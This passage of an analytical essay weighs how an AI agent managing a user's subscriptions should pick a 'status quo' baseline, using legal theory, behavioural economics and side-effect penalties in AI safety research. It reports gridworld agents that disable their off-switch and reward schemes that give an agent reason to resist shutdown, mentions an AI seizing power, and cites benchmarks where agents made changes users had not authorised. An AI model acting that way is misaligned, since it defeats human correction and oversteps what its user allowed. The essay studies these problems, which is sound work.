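If the agent does nothing, she will have the same five services next month, but her bill will rise from €102 to €106. Whether things have stayed the same depends on whether we look at the services or the bill. To hold the bill at €102, the agent would have to change a service, for example by moving her to a cheaper film plan with advertisements.

The philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, distinguish two meanings of "status quo". It can mean the present value of some quantity, or the state of affairs that results if nobody intervenes. Her bill is €102 at present and will be €106 if nobody intervenes. Researchers who try to program agents to change as little as possible have to choose between these two meanings. A developer who decides that its agent should keep things as they are still has to choose between them too.

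Her gym membership continues each month because the gym wrote a contract that renews unless she cancels. If the contract had lapsed by default, the same months of inattention would have left no membership for the agent to preserve. Sellers presumably like automatic renewal partly because forgetful customers keep paying. An agent that treats renewals as the status quo carries out the sellers' choice of default, though the user may have made no choice.

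### Sunstein's critique of status quo neutrality

Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about the American constitution years before he and Thaler wrote about cafeterias. In *The Partial Constitution* (1993), he argued that constitutional law treats existing arrangements as neutral and just, and any departure from them as partisan. He called this status quo neutrality. In his critical review, *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, the legal scholar Robert Bennett quotes Sunstein's definition, whose baseline is "what various people and groups now have", including their property, income, legal entitlements and preferences.

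Sunstein's main example was *Lochner v. New York*. As Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts, an 1895 New York law banned bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. In 1905 the US Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four, holding that it violated a liberty to make contracts that the Court found in the constitution's guarantee of due process. In a 1987 article, Sunstein argued that the judges' mistake was to treat as natural the market that operated under the common law, which is the body of rules on property, contracts and injuries that judges have built up case by case. Compared with that market, a limit on bakers' hours looked like government interference on behalf of one side. Many lawyers instead think the judges' mistake was to overrule an elected legislature without good authority.

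*The Constitution of Reasons* (West, 1994) sets out the premises behind this argument. The state includes the common law as well as the legislature, and without the law of property and contract there would be no markets. A baker's bargaining position, for example, depends on rules that let his employer own the ovens and exclude him from the bakery. A legislature that does not regulate his hours is therefore keeping one set of legal rules in force. Sunstein still wanted government to be neutral, by which he meant that it should have reasons that appeal to the public interest, whether it changes things or leaves them alone.

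Two rulings on minimum wages show how much depends on the baseline. In *Adkins v. Children's Hospital* (1923), the US Supreme Court struck down a minimum wage for women, which it regarded as a forced payment by employers to support the poor. In *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish* (1937), it upheld one, and described very low pay as a subsidy that employers received from the community. The law takes money from employers if the baseline is the market wage, but if the baseline is a wage that a worker can live on, employers who pay less are taking money from everybody else.

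The status quo rule has the same problem. An agent that leaves doubtful payments alone has no effect on anybody if the baseline is that those payments continue, but only because that baseline assumes the rule. The saver still pays €77 a month more than they wanted to, for the gift, the music and the gym, and the giver pays €40 more than they wanted to, for the gym alone.

### Bernstein's challenge to the history

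In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, the legal historian David Bernstein (2003) concluded that three of Sunstein's claims were demonstrably false: that the Court regarded the common law as natural, that it was protecting the existing distribution of wealth from redistribution, and that it abandoned *Lochner* when it realised it had been using the wrong baseline.

In a later exchange with the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar, Bernstein pointed out that the Court upheld the great majority of progressive laws challenged under the Fourteenth Amendment, including laws on child labour and compensation for injured workers. Apart from the one in *Lochner*, it upheld every limit on working hours that came before it. It also upheld openly redistributive laws, often unanimously. And it relied on *Lochner* in cases such as *Meyer v. Nebraska*, about teaching foreign languages to children, where nobody's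 wealth was at stake. Bernstein thinks the judges acted mainly from a belief in natural rights and, to a lesser extent, from distrust of laws that favoured one class.

In his *Reply* (2003), Sunstein conceded that his article was "not a work of legal history" and called Bernstein's article an extremely valuable addition. He still thought Bernstein's picture was incomplete. The Court held that the police power, a state's general authority to protect its people's health, safety and morals, did not extend to requiring minimum wages. Sunstein thought this narrow view of the power was closely connected to the use of the common law as a baseline. Amar, in *"De-habilitating" Lochner*, also continued to describe a period in which the Court struck down many reasonable reforms.

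Bernstein's evidence makes it hard to cite the Court of that era as proof that judges who start from the status quo will block redistribution. But Sunstein's philosophical point doesn't depend on what judges believed in 1905. A baker's wage depended on the law of contract whatever they thought, and leaving that law in place was a decision open to question. A better objection comes from the judges' own beliefs, as Bernstein describes them. Someone who believes in natural rights can say that the law of property merely protects claims people already have, so it isn't arbitrary just because a legislature could change it. This is a real reason to choose existing holdings as the baseline, but it is a contested moral reason, so the baseline still isn't neutral between moral views. The objection also gives little support to defaults such as a gym's automatic renewal of a membership, which hardly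 anyone considers a natural right.

Bennett objects that Sunstein uses "status quo" too loosely. Sunstein sometimes applies the phrase to widely held beliefs about men and women, and Bennett thinks that accusing someone of status quo neutrality in those cases means little more than that Sunstein disagrees with them. The charge is clearer when it concerns a specific arrangement that somebody set up and could have set up differently, such as automatic renewal.

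### How strongly people prefer what they have

Psychologists and economists have good evidence that people stay with existing arrangements more than their preferences explain. This weakens one possible defense of the rule, that the user's own conduct supports it because she has kept paying for these things every month.

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave 486 students, mostly first-year business students, a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one, a great-uncle has left the student some money. Some students read that it came as cash and chose between four investments. Others read that much of it was already in one of the four, and that moving it would cost almost nothing. The table shows how often students chose each investment.

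| Investment | No existing investment | When it was the existing one | When another was the existing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate-risk shares | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| High-risk shares | 18% | 28% | 21% |
| Treasury bills | 18% | 29% | 17% |
| Municipal bonds | 32% | 47% | 21% |

The groups were small, and for this question only the result for municipal bonds was clearly more than chance. But the same pattern recurred throughout the questionnaire. In 46 of 66 comparisons, students chose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often when nothing was, and least often when something else was. From all the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that

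s = 0.177 + 0.83n,

where n is the share of people who choose an option when there is no status quo and s is the share who choose it when it is the status quo. Two equally popular options would each have an n of 0.5. If one of them became the status quo, about 59 percent of people would choose it and 41 percent would choose the other. With four equally popular options, the share choosing the favoured one would rise from 25 to 38.5 percent. Unpopular options gain the most from being the status quo.

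The students were not spending their own money, and one series of questions, about leasing aircraft, gave mixed results. *Revisiting status quo bias* replicated four scenarios with two groups of just over 300 Americans and found strong support for the bias in three of them.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. Harvard offered its staff several health plans, some of them new. In 1986, among employees aged 52 to 61, half of those who had first enrolled before 1980 had the old Blue Cross plan, compared with about a quarter of those who had enrolled in the past two years. The gap was at least 20 percentage points in every younger age group. Fewer than 4 percent of employees changed plans in a typical year. Members of a national retirement scheme for teachers and academics could change how they divided future contributions between shares and bonds at no cost, but only 28 percent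 had ever done so.

Some of this loyalty was probably sensible. Blue Cross let patients choose their doctor, and several hundred employees moved to a cheaper Blue Cross plan when one appeared, which suggests they wanted to keep this feature and not the plan itself. A study of electricity customers in California is harder to explain this way. As Bostrom and Ord report, researchers offered six combinations of price and reliability to two groups, one with much more reliable power than the other. About 60 percent of the reliable group chose to keep what they had, and under 6 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58 percent kept their unreliable service and under 6 percent chose the reliable one.

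These results weaken the inference that people want whatever they keep paying for. The gym-goer may still value her membership, but she might have kept paying for almost any gym. Samuelson and Zeckhauser add that in daily life, unlike in an experiment, people often don't notice that they have a decision to make, for example when a subscription renews without a message to the customer.

### The reversal test

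Bostrom and Ord designed a test for this kind of bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They applied it to the genetic enhancement of human intelligence, but it works for any quantity that someone could raise or lower. The charity gift is the easiest of the five subscriptions to test, because she could give more or less than €20. Suppose a developer's staff believe the agent should leave the gift alone because any change would make things worse. The test has four steps.

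1. Take a proposed change that they think would have bad results overall, such as cutting the gift to €10.
2. Consider a change in the opposite direction, such as raising it to €30.
3. If they think this would be bad too, they are committed to the view that €20 is better than the amounts on either side of it, and they have to explain why.
4. If they cannot explain it, there is reason to suspect that they favour €20 only because it is the present amount.

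The reasoning behind the third step is that few of the possible values of a quantity are better than the values around them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them, unless something had made it so. The staff can explain why €20 would be better than nearby amounts if the user chose it after working out what she could afford, but not if it was the amount already selected on the charity's website.

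People can also pass the test by showing that the disruption caused by a change would outweigh its benefits. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument against making everybody four inches taller, since clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height. But they warn that the disruption usually happens once, while the benefit continues. For example, avoiding a ten-minute cancellation form is a weak reason to keep paying €40 a month indefinitely.

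To deal with such replies, they added a double reversal test. Suppose the user's bank starts taking €5 out of each donation, and she raises her payment to €25 so that the charity still receives €20. A year later the bank drops the fee, so the charity receives the full €25. Should she go back to €20? If so, she does prefer the lower amount. If not, she has a strong reason to think that raising the gift to €25 would have been right even without the fee, because the result would have been the same. The test contrasts the two meanings of the status quo, since keeping things as they were meant changing her payment in the first year and leaving it alone in the second.

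The test can't show whether the saver or the giver is right. The saver thinks €10 would be better than €20, and the giver may think €30 would be, so neither has to justify a preference for the present amount, and neither shows any sign of bias. The test also covers only the results of a change, but an agent that raised a donation without permission would do wrong even if €30 were the ideal amount.

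The test works less well on the gym membership, which she can only keep or cancel. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the test's burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise.

### Reasons to value what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism in his 2011 essay *Rescuing Conservatism*. He thought that people have a reason to keep something valuable even if they could replace it with something slightly better. Someone who would destroy a good painting whenever doing so made way for a slightly better one does not value the painting, only the amount of value in the world. Cohen also thought that a thing can matter to a person because of her history with it, as an old pencil or a family photograph might. In 2015 Jacob Nebel argued that if Cohen is right,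 some of what psychologists call status quo bias may be rational.

Bostrom and Ord allow for something similar. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each student the chance to swap for the other gift. About 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord say this was no mistake if the students had grown fond of their gifts in those few minutes. The inherited investments are better evidence of bias, since nobody had any history with those imaginary shares.

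Cohen's argument protects the photos well, because they are valuable and hers. It is a much weaker reason to keep the gym's old price or a film service she has stopped watching, because it protects valuable things, and a payment is not valuable merely because it already exists. Cohen also said his conservatism gave no reason to preserve injustice. An agent that followed him would therefore have to judge which of the user's existing arrangements were worth keeping. Developers liked the status quo rule because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

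Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who wrote against the French Revolution, gave a different reason for leaving settled arrangements alone. He thought that long-standing institutions contain the experience of many generations, and that one person's reasoning is a poor substitute for it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a small West German town that the government had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered scores of layouts for the new town, and the residents chose one extraordinarily like the old town, including its winding streets. Samuelson and Zeckhauser regard this as bias. A follower of Burke could answer that the old streets suited the town in ways no planner had written down, and a follower of Cohen could answer that the residents loved their town.

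Burke's argument applies best to arrangements that many people have tried out and adjusted over a long time. Her subscriptions have survived mostly because she hasn't paid attention to them. A modest version of the argument does apply to the backup. She may have set it up after losing a phone, for reasons she has half forgotten and the agent can't see. The agent can infer little about why the backup exists from her never having opened it.

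A more practical reason to keep things as they are is that people rely on them. Sunstein himself defends protecting existing property, arguing that it lets people form stable expectations, make plans and stay independent of the state's whims. Bennett finds this hard to reconcile with the demand that government always have a reason for leaving things alone. He argues that if officials had to reconsider existing holdings with every new proposal, they would create the instability that property is supposed to prevent.

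Other people rely on the user's payments in the same way. Her brother expects to have music tomorrow, and the charity may have planned its spending around regular gifts. Their reliance has some weight even if nobody ever thought carefully about the arrangement, but it is mostly a reason to warn them. If the agent gave the brother a month's notice, he could start his own plan, and his reliance would no longer be much of a reason to continue hers. The saver also relies on her agent to have cancelled what she asked it to cancel.

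### The value of being able to change course

When the agent is unsure what the user wants, it can sometimes wait until it knows more. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that if developing land is irreversible and better information is coming, leaving the land alone has extra value because it keeps both choices open. Economists call this option value.

The argument works well for the backup. Keeping it costs €10 a month, and cancelling it would destroy her photos after 30 days. Let p be the chance that she wants the photos, and V what losing them would cost her, in euros. Suppose she would not notice a cancellation in time, but the agent can learn her wishes within a month by waiting. The expected cost is pV for cancelling now and 10(1 − p) for waiting, since the €10 is wasted only if she doesn't want the photos. If p is 5 percent and V is €1,000, cancelling costs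 €50 on average and waiting costs €9.50.

This result doesn't depend much on the exact value of the photos. With the same p, waiting is better whenever she values the photos at more than €190. Users with very different ideas of a good life could agree that their photos are worth more than that, although a user who regarded old photos as clutter would not.

It does depend on the agent learning something. Let r be the chance each month that her wishes become clear. The expected number of payments before then is 1/r, so the cost of waiting becomes

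10(1 − p) / r.

If r is one half, this is €19, and waiting is still better. If r is one tenth, it is €95, and cancelling is better on average, even though it may destroy the photos. An agent that keeps the backup without ever telling her there is a question has almost no chance of getting an answer, so it can hardly justify the payments as a way to keep her options open.

If the provider lets customers restart an account within the 30 days, the agent could cancel today, tell her, and restore the backup if she objects. She would have the same choice for the next month as if the agent had waited. But if she never replies, she loses the photos if the agent cancelled, and keeps paying €10 a month if it waited. Waiting is the better risk for now, because she can stop paying at any time but cannot recover the photos. This reason for waiting no longer applies if the agent first saves a copy of them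 somewhere safe.

For the other subscriptions, the argument leads to different results from the status quo rule. She can rejoin the film service at any time, at the price she would have been paying anyway, so the argument gives hardly any reason to keep it. She can restart the donation and make up the missed months. She would permanently lose the gym's old price, but keeping it costs €40 a month, four times as much as keeping the photos, and she would pay only €10 a month more if she returned.

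Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty alone is not a reason to leave things as they are, because a change can also turn out better than expected. It is a reason only when the possible losses, weighted by how likely they are, exceed the possible gains. The losses clearly exceed the gains for the photos, but probably not for a film service that she can cancel and restart.

Waiting also removes options. The gym will not refund the €40 she pays this month, so she can't recover that money any more than she could recover the old price. If the saver needs another €77 by Friday to reserve a place on a training course, she may lose the place because the agent keeps making payments it is unsure about while it waits for certainty. Somebody has to decide whether to protect the membership or the course, and already having the membership doesn't settle that. A rule of waiting suits users whose plans depend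 on what they already have better than users who are trying to start something new.

Sometimes caution requires the agent to make a change. If the user's gym contract renewed on Friday for a whole year, leaving it alone would commit her to €480. If the agent cancelled it, she would lose her old price, so rejoining at once would cost her an extra €120 over a year. If she never went back, cancelling would cost her nothing.

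## Computing the least change

For about a decade, AI researchers have tried to write "change no more than you need to" as a formula a machine can compute. If they could do this without listing what people value, developers would have a fallback rule that protected the user's photos even if nobody had told the agent that photos matter.

The work began in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. If a designer rewards a robot only for crossing a room quickly, the robot will break a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would need a separate penalty for each other thing the robot might damage. Victoria Krakovna, who has worked on this problem at DeepMind, described a shortcut on the podcast AXRP (2021) that she called "minimalistic value alignment". Human values are complicated, but a general rule such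 as having little impact might capture much of what people don't want.

### A penalty for side effects

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a total reward at each step of

r − β · d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′ is a baseline state, and d measures how far s is from s′. The number β sets how heavily the distance counts. With a suitable β, the robot walks round the vase, because the shortcut would save it little. It still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty.

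A designer who uses this formula has to choose the baseline, the measure and β.

### Three baselines

The starting state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The first two match the two meanings of "status quo" that Bostrom and Ord distinguished.

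In the subscriptions example, suppose d is the difference in euros between next month's bill and the baseline bill. The starting bill is €102, and the bill if the agent never acts is €106. The last column of the table shows the results if d is instead the number of changed services.

| Action | Next month's bill | Distance from starting state (€) | Distance from inaction (€) | Services changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
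| Do nothing | €106 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Move her to a €15 film plan with advertisements | €102 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Cancel the films | €87 | 15 | 19 | 1 |

Under the starting state baseline, the agent gets a penalty of 4β for doing nothing, because the film price goes up by itself. It can avoid the penalty by moving her to a plan she never asked for. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Counting services instead of euros reverses the ranking, since doing nothing then has no penalty and switching her plan has a penalty of β. The saver would probably count euros, and the user's brother would count services.

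Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency* that each baseline also contains an assumption about the world. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world is already well arranged when the agent arrives. One who uses inaction assumes that processes already under way will arrange it well, and one who uses stepwise inaction assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging it in response to the agent. The first assumption is reasonable for a kitchen that somebody has organised for cooking, but much less so for payments that renew until somebody objects.

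In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), told a reader that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to separate the agent's effects from everything else. She added that if someone dies while the agent is doing nothing, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This builds the disputed distinction between doing and allowing harm into the formula.

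One of those disputes concerned an assistant who accepts a job and then leaves part of it undone. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that an earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein compared the world with one in which the agent was never deployed. That world can differ from one in which the agent is present but idle. If the user would have cancelled the films and the gym herself that evening, her bill without an agent would have been €47. Under that proposal, an idle agent then counts as raising her bill by €59, although it has changed nothing compared with the idle world.

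### Offsetting and delayed effects

The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. Suppose it cancels the films and collects its reward. A month later the service is still off, but it would still be running if the agent had never acted, so the agent is penalized another 19β, and again every month after that. It can end the penalties by resubscribing, which researchers call offsetting.

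Turner and colleagues introduced stepwise inaction to keep an agent from undoing its own changes. Once the agent has cancelled the films, the next comparison starts from a world without them. Leaving them off then adds no penalty, while resubscribing adds a penalty of 19β, so the agent has no reason to resubscribe.

But a comparison made right after each action misses delayed effects. On the day the agent cancels the backup, the photos exist whether or not it acts, so it receives no penalty for their loss. When the provider erases them 30 days later, they vanish even if the agent does nothing that day, so it receives no penalty then either. To catch such effects, researchers have the agent simulate two futures, one in which it takes the action and then stays idle, and one in which it stays idle from the start.

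How far ahead the agent looks then matters. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, nine steps ahead in their experiments. If each step is one day, the agent would not see the photos disappear. Krakovna and colleagues included all later steps, but multiplied the weight by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, at each step. The share of the total weight on day 30 or later is γ³⁰, which is about 74 percent if γ is 0.99 and 4 percent if it is 0.9. A small change in γ can therefore almost remove the photos from the calculation.

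Even an agent that looks far enough ahead can behave badly under stepwise inaction. It receives the full penalty for losing the photos when it cancels the backup. After that, their loss is the default, so the agent gains nothing by reopening the account on day 20 and may be penalized for the change. Vika gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and then has no further reason to brake.

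She suggests going back to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done, so that it would lose more reward than it gained by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward might be large enough to make the agent ignore the harm its finished work does later, that many tasks have no end point, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that designers need a new baseline that discourages an agent from undoing its task but lets it clean up after itself.

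### Relative reachability

Euros and services are measures that somebody picked for this example. Researchers wanted a measure that would work for any task. An early candidate was whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state, but this gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced it with relative reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

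S is the set of all possible states and |S| is how many there are. The sum is over every x in S. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can reach x from s, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1. In the simplest version, R is 1 for any state the agent can reliably reach, however long it takes. The formula gives the average loss in reachability, and the "max" means gains don't count.

The user currently has five things: the films, the donation, the music plan, the gym at its old price and the photos. If a state records which of these she has, there are 32 states, all reachable now. The agent can restart the films, the donation and the music at any time, so cancelling them removes no states and gives a distance of 0. Cancelling the gym rules out the 16 states in which she has it at the old price, which gives a distance of 16/32, or 0.5. Cancelling the backup and letting the photos be deleted also gives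 0.5.

So this measure protects the photos without a rule about photos, but it gives a gym discount the same protection. With a large β, the agent would keep the gym and the backup and cancel the rest. The giver would lose the two payments she cares about most, and the agent would incur no penalty for cancelling them because somebody could restart them later.

The result also depends on how finely the designer describes the world. If she records the photos as two albums, there are 64 states, and losing both albums rules out 48 of them. The distance for the backup rises to 0.75 while the gym stays at 0.5, although nothing in the user's life has changed. Krakovna and colleagues accept that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggest weighting each state, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

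### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure instead how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, which they call auxiliary goals. Their penalty for taking action a in state s is

P(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under goal i, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent maximises

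R(s, a) − λ · P(s, a) / C(s),

where R is the task reward, λ does the job of β, and C(s) is a scaling term, such as the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Krakovna and colleagues write the same measure as an average over the goals instead of a sum.

Suppose the two auxiliary goals are having money and watching films, and doing nothing means waiting a month. If the agent cancels the film service now, it can do better at the money goal by €19, the price of a month's subscription. It does no worse at the film goal, because it can resubscribe at any time. The penalty before scaling is therefore 19, all of it from money the user saves.

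Turner and colleagues penalise absolute changes, which include gains as well as losses, because an agent about to be switched off could improve its prospects at almost every goal by preventing the shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Penalising gains too makes the agent easier to correct, but it also discourages some changes that people would welcome, as Krakovna and colleagues point out. A designer who penalises both is making a sensible value judgement, which is to put human control ahead of some benefits to the user.

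### The gridworld experiments

Both teams tested their formulas in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares. The agents in these experiments from 2018 and 2019 were much simpler than today's, but the effect of each choice was clear.

Krakovna and colleagues scored behaviour from 0 for the unwanted result to 1 for the best possible one. In one test, set in a sushi restaurant, a dish moved along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer while the agent walked to a goal. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, but an agent with relative reachability and the starting state baseline scored 0 because it took the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. The other two baselines gave nearly perfect scores. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. Most versions of the penalty with the inaction baseline made the agent put the vase back to be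 broken, while every version with stepwise inaction left the vase safe. In both tests, a badly chosen penalty did more harm than no penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested the agent in five rooms, each with a different way to fail. The agent could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on the belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone.

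| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Attainable utility, inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
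| Attainable utility, stepwise, all changes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Each auxiliary goal assigned a random number to every state of the room. Turner and colleagues found that five such goals were enough to prevent side effects. This is the best evidence that a penalty can protect what people care about when nobody has told the agent what that is.

Human preferences did enter the experiments in other ways. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one whose behaviour scored best on a measure of the designer's true preferences, which the agent never saw. The rooms also contained only things that somebody had thought worth including, such as crates, vases and people. A random goal in such a room will often concern one of them, whereas a random goal about the user's accounts could just as easily concern the reference number on a payment.

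### What Lindner and colleagues concluded

By 2021, Lindner and colleagues thought the approach promising but saw unsolved problems in all three choices. Inaction is not always a safe baseline, because a driver who does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. Where small actions have large, unpredictable consequences, nearly everything the agent does moves the world far from the baseline, so a heavy penalty may stop it from acting at all.

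They also argued that a measure needs some notion of which effects are bad. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may then choose a reaction that produces a small amount of poison over one that produces a larger amount of oxygen. A designer can make attainable utility distinguish good effects from bad ones by choosing suitable auxiliary goals, but she then has to describe what people value after all.

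The value of β is also hard to set. Turner and colleagues suggested that a designer start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues replied that the agent may go straight from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

In the subscriptions example, suppose that the agent treats all five as unused and earns 10 points for each one it cancels, and that d is the change in her bill from the inaction baseline. The agent will cancel a subscription with price p only if 10 is more than βp, so β must be below 10/p.

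| Subscription | Price next month | The agent cancels if β is below |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud backup | €10 | 1.00 |
| Family music plan | €17 | 0.59 |
| Films | €19 | 0.53 |
| Charity gift | €20 | 0.50 |
| Gym | €40 | 0.25 |

With β above 1, the agent does nothing. As the designer lowers β, the agent cancels the backup first, because €10 is the smallest change to the bill. At 0.7 it cancels only the backup, so under a setting meant to be cautious, the user loses her photos and still pays for everything she wanted to drop.

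### Side effects in language-model agents

Researchers still use these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise inaction baseline because it penalizes each effect only once and never penalizes doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators. They leave the designer to choose the baseline action, the evaluators and what counts as a loss.

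*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions instead of measuring distances. It separates actions that change nothing, actions the agent can undo exactly, actions it can only compensate for with some loss, and actions it can't put right. Cancelling the gym membership is hard to classify, because only the user can say whether rejoining at a higher price would make up for losing the old membership.

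*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses empowerment, a measure that requires no list of goals. Empowerment is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. Krakovna and colleagues had already explained why it is a poor measure of side effects. If an agent destroys one option and creates another, its empowerment can stay the same, so an agent that replaced the sushi with a vase might receive no penalty.

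Side effects are common in today's agents, and *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) warns that users may overlook them when the task itself succeeds. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), nearly 60 percent of the reported failures of coding agents caused high or critical damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of the 2,211 runs, the agent made a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user only asked it to answer a customer. The rate ranged by model from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

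To get these figures, the researchers gave up on a generic measure and instead listed the changes the user had authorised for each task. They counted any other change as a violation, apart from a few bookkeeping steps. If the request was ambiguous, the list was empty, so an agent that acted before asking was always in the wrong. The researchers call this boundary an explicit default and do not claim it is universally correct. When they counted only changes visible to outsiders, the rate fell to 7.6 percent.

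Three people who had not worked on the test then judged a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the official verdict on 72 of those, but they had no clear majority on some others. They also thought the agent needed to ask on only 10 of 13 tasks that the test classed as ambiguous. Even in office work, what a request covers is partly a matter of opinion, though most people may agree that commenting on the ticket goes too far.

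### Whether a generic measure is less partisan than a list of values

A designer who uses any of these formulas makes several value judgements. By choosing a baseline, she decides which arrangements count as no change. Her description of the world determines which losses the agent can detect, and her measure determines how those losses compare and whether the measure also penalises gains. The value she gives β determines how much of the user's task the agent should give up to protect everything else.

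A defender can reply that a formula for preserving options is still far less partisan than a list of what is good. A list that protects gifts to charity but not gym memberships favours the giver. The formula mentions neither, and a designer can adopt it without believing that generosity is better than fitness, so it satisfies neutrality of justification. It is also harder to rig, because anyone who wanted to favour charities would have to do it through weights or state descriptions, which outsiders could inspect if the developer published them.

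The reply is strongest for disasters. Commenting on Vika's post, Turner thought that stopping a very capable AI from seizing power might not require knowing what things mean to people. He expected that preventing ordinary side effects would require it, since how much worse it is to run over cats than pigeons depends on one's values. A machine taking control of everything would be bad on almost any conception of the good, so a penalty that prevented this would barely favour one set of values over another. Choosing between a donation and a gym membership is much more like the cats and pigeons case, because it also depends on one's values.

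The formula also tends to lose its neutrality as designers make it more useful. In a 2019 online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna worried that a penalty with random goals would, in the real world, mostly respond to things like the positions of air molecules. She suspected that no useful measure could be truly independent of values. Another contributor, Daniel Filan, thought a working measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes, and that a designer who had such a description might as well teach the AI human values directly. Rohin Shah, quoted in the discussion, doubted that a measure could be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do useful work.

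Krakovna replied that independence from values is not very important in itself, and that a measure only has to be easier to design than a full account of what people want. That is a good answer for someone trying to make AI safer, but it accepts that the measure may depend on values, which is what anyone looking for a neutral fallback rule hoped to avoid.

A small change can still favor some goals over others. In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019), Evan Hubinger calls a method of pursuing goals value-neutral if it doesn't help some goals more than others. To measure this, he takes the gain each goal would receive from the method, compared with doing nothing, and computes the standard deviation of those gains. Unlike Turner's penalty, which adds up the sizes of the changes, this measures how unequal they are.

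A tester could apply the same calculation to fallback rules. Suppose one rule leaves the saver and the giver each €50 a month better off by their own standards, and another leaves the saver €10 better off and the giver €10 worse off. The first rule has a total impact of 100 and a standard deviation of 0, while the second has a total impact of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The second rule therefore changes less but is less neutral.

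Hubinger's measure is a version of neutrality of effects, so the tester still has to choose a baseline, a set of goals and a common unit. One reader pointed out that some goals, such as building perpetual motion machines, gain nothing from any method, so including them makes every method look biased.

The reasons for using a generic penalty are therefore less partisan than the reasons for using a list, but its results are not reliably less partisan. Relative reachability suits people who like to keep their options open better than it suits a user whose donation expresses a settled commitment. Weights could correct this, as Krakovna and colleagues proposed. But weights learned from people in general would give this user the majority's priorities, and to set weights that match her own, the agent would have to find out what she cares about.

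## Guessing the user's wishes, asking, or drawing lots

Instead of relying on its developer's opinion about which of the user's subscriptions matter most, an agent could guess what she would have wanted, ask her, or draw lots. Under any of these rules, the developer could say it had taken no view on whether a donation matters more than a gym membership.

### How courts guess

Contracts, like instructions, are incomplete, and courts have long filled the gaps by guessing. In a 1989 article, *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, the law professors Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner compared the majoritarian default, which follows most people's choice, with two others. A tailored default supplies the term these particular parties would have chosen. A penalty default supplies a term at least one of them will dislike, which gives them a reason to write their own.

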